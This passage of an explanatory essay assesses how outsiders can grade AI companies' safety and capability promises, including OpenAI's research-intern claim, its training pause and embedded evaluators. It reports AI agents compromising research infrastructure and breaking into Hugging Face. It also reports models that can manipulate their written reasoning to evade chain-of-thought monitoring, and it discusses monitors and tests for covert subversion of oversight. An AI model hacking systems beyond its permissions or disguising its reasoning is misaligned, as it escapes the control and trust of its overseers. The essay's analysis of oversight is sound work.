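or one in eight. The real chance would be lower, because more than half of the tasks needed help and some of them were shorter than eight hours.

OpenAI's claim may still be true, since an intern who needs correcting once or twice a day can be valuable and the definition allows for human direction. But OpenAI gave no success rate for tasks of several days in the text of its announcement, so readers have to take the most demanding part of the definition on trust. Without a pass mark, the company could probably have announced success a few months earlier or later on similar evidence.

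In November OpenAI published more measurements in a second post, *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running models). To its credit, OpenAI published figures that make its intern look uneven, though they would have been more useful in September, alongside the claim of success.

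OpenAI's next goal is due in March 2028, and its wording has also varied. Altman spoke of a "legitimate AI researcher", while the company now describes an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment. Kahn interprets this to mean that the system would set its own research questions and need less human input. OpenAI reports "strong progress". It still has more than a year to publish a list of test tasks, a required success rate and a limit on human help before it knows the result.

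### A training pause seven weeks before the announcement

The summer before the intern deadline tested whether OpenAI would interrupt its research for safety reasons.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shuts down a service that it uses for training |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model |
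| 18 August | OpenAI describes a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 6 September | OpenAI announces that it has met the research-intern goal |

During the two-week pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August the company also slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In its August account, OpenAI wrote that the pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

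Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's figures partly support this. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute for Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work into its new, more secure environments first.

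In the week after 7 August, OpenAI cut the chips for Astra-class models by more than half, and other models took up about 85 percent of the lost compute. This figure and OpenAI's published percentage changes imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI attributes the small drop to researchers finding other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. It didn't say how much of that work concerned safety.

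A pause on one model may barely slow a company whose goal is general, such as automating research, because staff can keep working towards it with a different model. To slow research as a whole, a government or board would have to limit total compute or specify what the company could do with the chips that the pause freed.

OpenAI's pause hardly conflicted with its September deadline, so it does not show that the company put safety ahead of the deadline. The goal depended mainly on agents that researchers were already using, while the pause mainly affected the training of newer models. OpenAI did stop some of its models from running code in its research clusters, but it restored a more restricted service fairly quickly. The 3.1 figure comes from mid-August, when many workloads were still on hold.

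The pause shows that OpenAI will interrupt valuable training after an incident as serious as its agents breaking into Hugging Face. We know less about what it would do if researchers had only a worrying test result and a deadline was close. The 2028 goal could be a harder case, because OpenAI might need its largest planned run to reach the goal but has promised to wait for more evidence of alignment before starting that run.

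Pachocki published his essay calling for slowdowns the day OpenAI announced its success. The Next Web noted that this looked odd because he runs the company's research. Kahn also noticed a tension within the essay, because Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people need them to build defences. A company that accepts that argument could treat a safety problem as a reason to reach its capability target sooner.

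### The interpretability goal for 2027

OpenAI's intern goal is about what a system can do, so people can check it by watching the system do the task. Anthropic's interpretability goal is harder to grade because it involves finding a system's faults, and nobody has a complete list of them.

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which could mean the beginning or the end of that year. He also said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The two dates don't contradict each other, because a full diagnosis is more than detecting most problems. But whereas Webb had added two years to Kennedy's date for the Moon landing, Anthropic set a date at least three years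 earlier than its chief executive's forecast for something similar.

Anthropic left this goal out of its roadmap. Under the retired alignment goal, staff only had to use interpretability, which they could do without knowing what share of a model's problems it detects.

To calculate that share, researchers would have to divide the problems they found by all the problems that exist, including the ones nobody has found. Ecologists face a similar difficulty when they count fish in a lake, and they get around it by catching fish twice and seeing how many turn up both times. Suppose that interpretability finds 30 problems in a model, ordinary testing finds 40, and 24 are on both lists. If the two methods are independent, the estimated total is

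30 × 40 ÷ 24 = 50

and interpretability has found 60 percent of them, which is "most". But suppose another 50 problems are so subtle that neither method can find them. The true total is then 100, and interpretability has found only 30 percent. The researchers would see exactly the same lists in both cases.

A company can test its methods for finding faults in a model by planting some itself. In his essay, Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model an alignment problem and several other teams looked for it. More than one of them succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. The tools can therefore help, but whether the result applies to faults that arise by accident depends on whether the planted ones resemble them.

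Other companies now use related tools. OpenAI's new monitoring system begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. A detector can be a useful first filter even if it misses a lot, so using one is weak evidence that Anthropic's goal is close.

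The need for interpretability tools has grown. Companies often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. According to Kahn, Pachocki warned that this check is becoming less dependable, because advanced models can manipulate what they write and sometimes complete multi-step tasks without writing down any reasoning. Interpretability tools could partly replace the check if they were ready, but Anthropic does not appear to have published a detection rate that outsiders could use to judge how close they are.

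### Promises that outsiders have graded

Outsiders have graded some AI companies' promises without special access. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks from their models. The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check whether a company had published a document by then.

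Even this simple target was open to interpretation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in February 2025 that covered only unspecified future models, and said it would issue a revised version within three months. In May, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the date had passed without one. xAI published its finished framework that August. A lenient grader might say that xAI met the Seoul deadline with its draft and missed only its own later deadline, but a stricter one would say that the draft didn't fulfill xAI's promise because it covered none of the company's current models.

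Wang, Huang and colleagues graded a broader set of promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the American government, on subjects such as testing models and protecting their weights from theft. The researchers scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on these commitments. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 percent.

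The average score for the security of model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent. A zero doesn't prove that a company had poor security, since work it kept private earned no credit, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. A company could also score well by publishing a good description of weak precautions.

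The scores are therefore better evidence of companies' openness than of their safety. Openness is still worth measuring, because a promise that nobody can check gives the public little assurance. But OpenAI's 83 percent score does not cover its compute pledge, which was not one of the eight commitments. The commitments also lacked target dates, so the researchers could not grade whether companies met them on time.

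### What evaluators inside a company can grade

Outsiders need access to private work to check claims about it. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | An important limit |
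|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase concentrates on that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
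| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, to help monitor and correct training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that their access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the staff who take part. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

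OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. That is a fair defence of starting with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the pledge an overpromise that the company wanted to walk back quietly. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting a separate White House accord and did not mention what Altman had promised in September.

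The evaluators can still settle important questions within these limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will test four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert oversight during internal use. One clear counterexample in OpenAI's records would refute that claim, although finding none would not prove it. The team has the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited its work, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

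METR's work at Anthropic shows what such access can add. Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR used one of the private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but readers could not tell how close to two the estimate was. Like the students who had found eight words out of nine, the company was just short of a threshold, where small choices of wording or method matter most.

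METR could not give an exact answer either in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although its team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). So an independent judge with good data can still find it hard to say whether a company has crossed a threshold of two.

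Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could freely state its main conclusions, including its agreement that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but outsiders cannot check how it reached them. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is competent and willing to disagree with the company. It did disagree in May, when METR (2026) concluded that the argument on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions.

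Checking a model's abilities is also different from checking whether a company kept its promise. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it said it had not set out to check compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. None of the four assignments at OpenAI covers the compute pledge, the research-intern claim or the four-year alignment goal. An evaluator could check the compute pledge using allocation records and the intern claim by giving agents new research tasks that take several days, but OpenAI would have to agree to both.

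The alignment goal would be harder to grade because it concerns future systems, to which evaluators have no more access than OpenAI does. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Transluce will at least give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce also plans a broader assessment of OpenAI's alignment tests in early 2027, a few months before the four-year goal is due.
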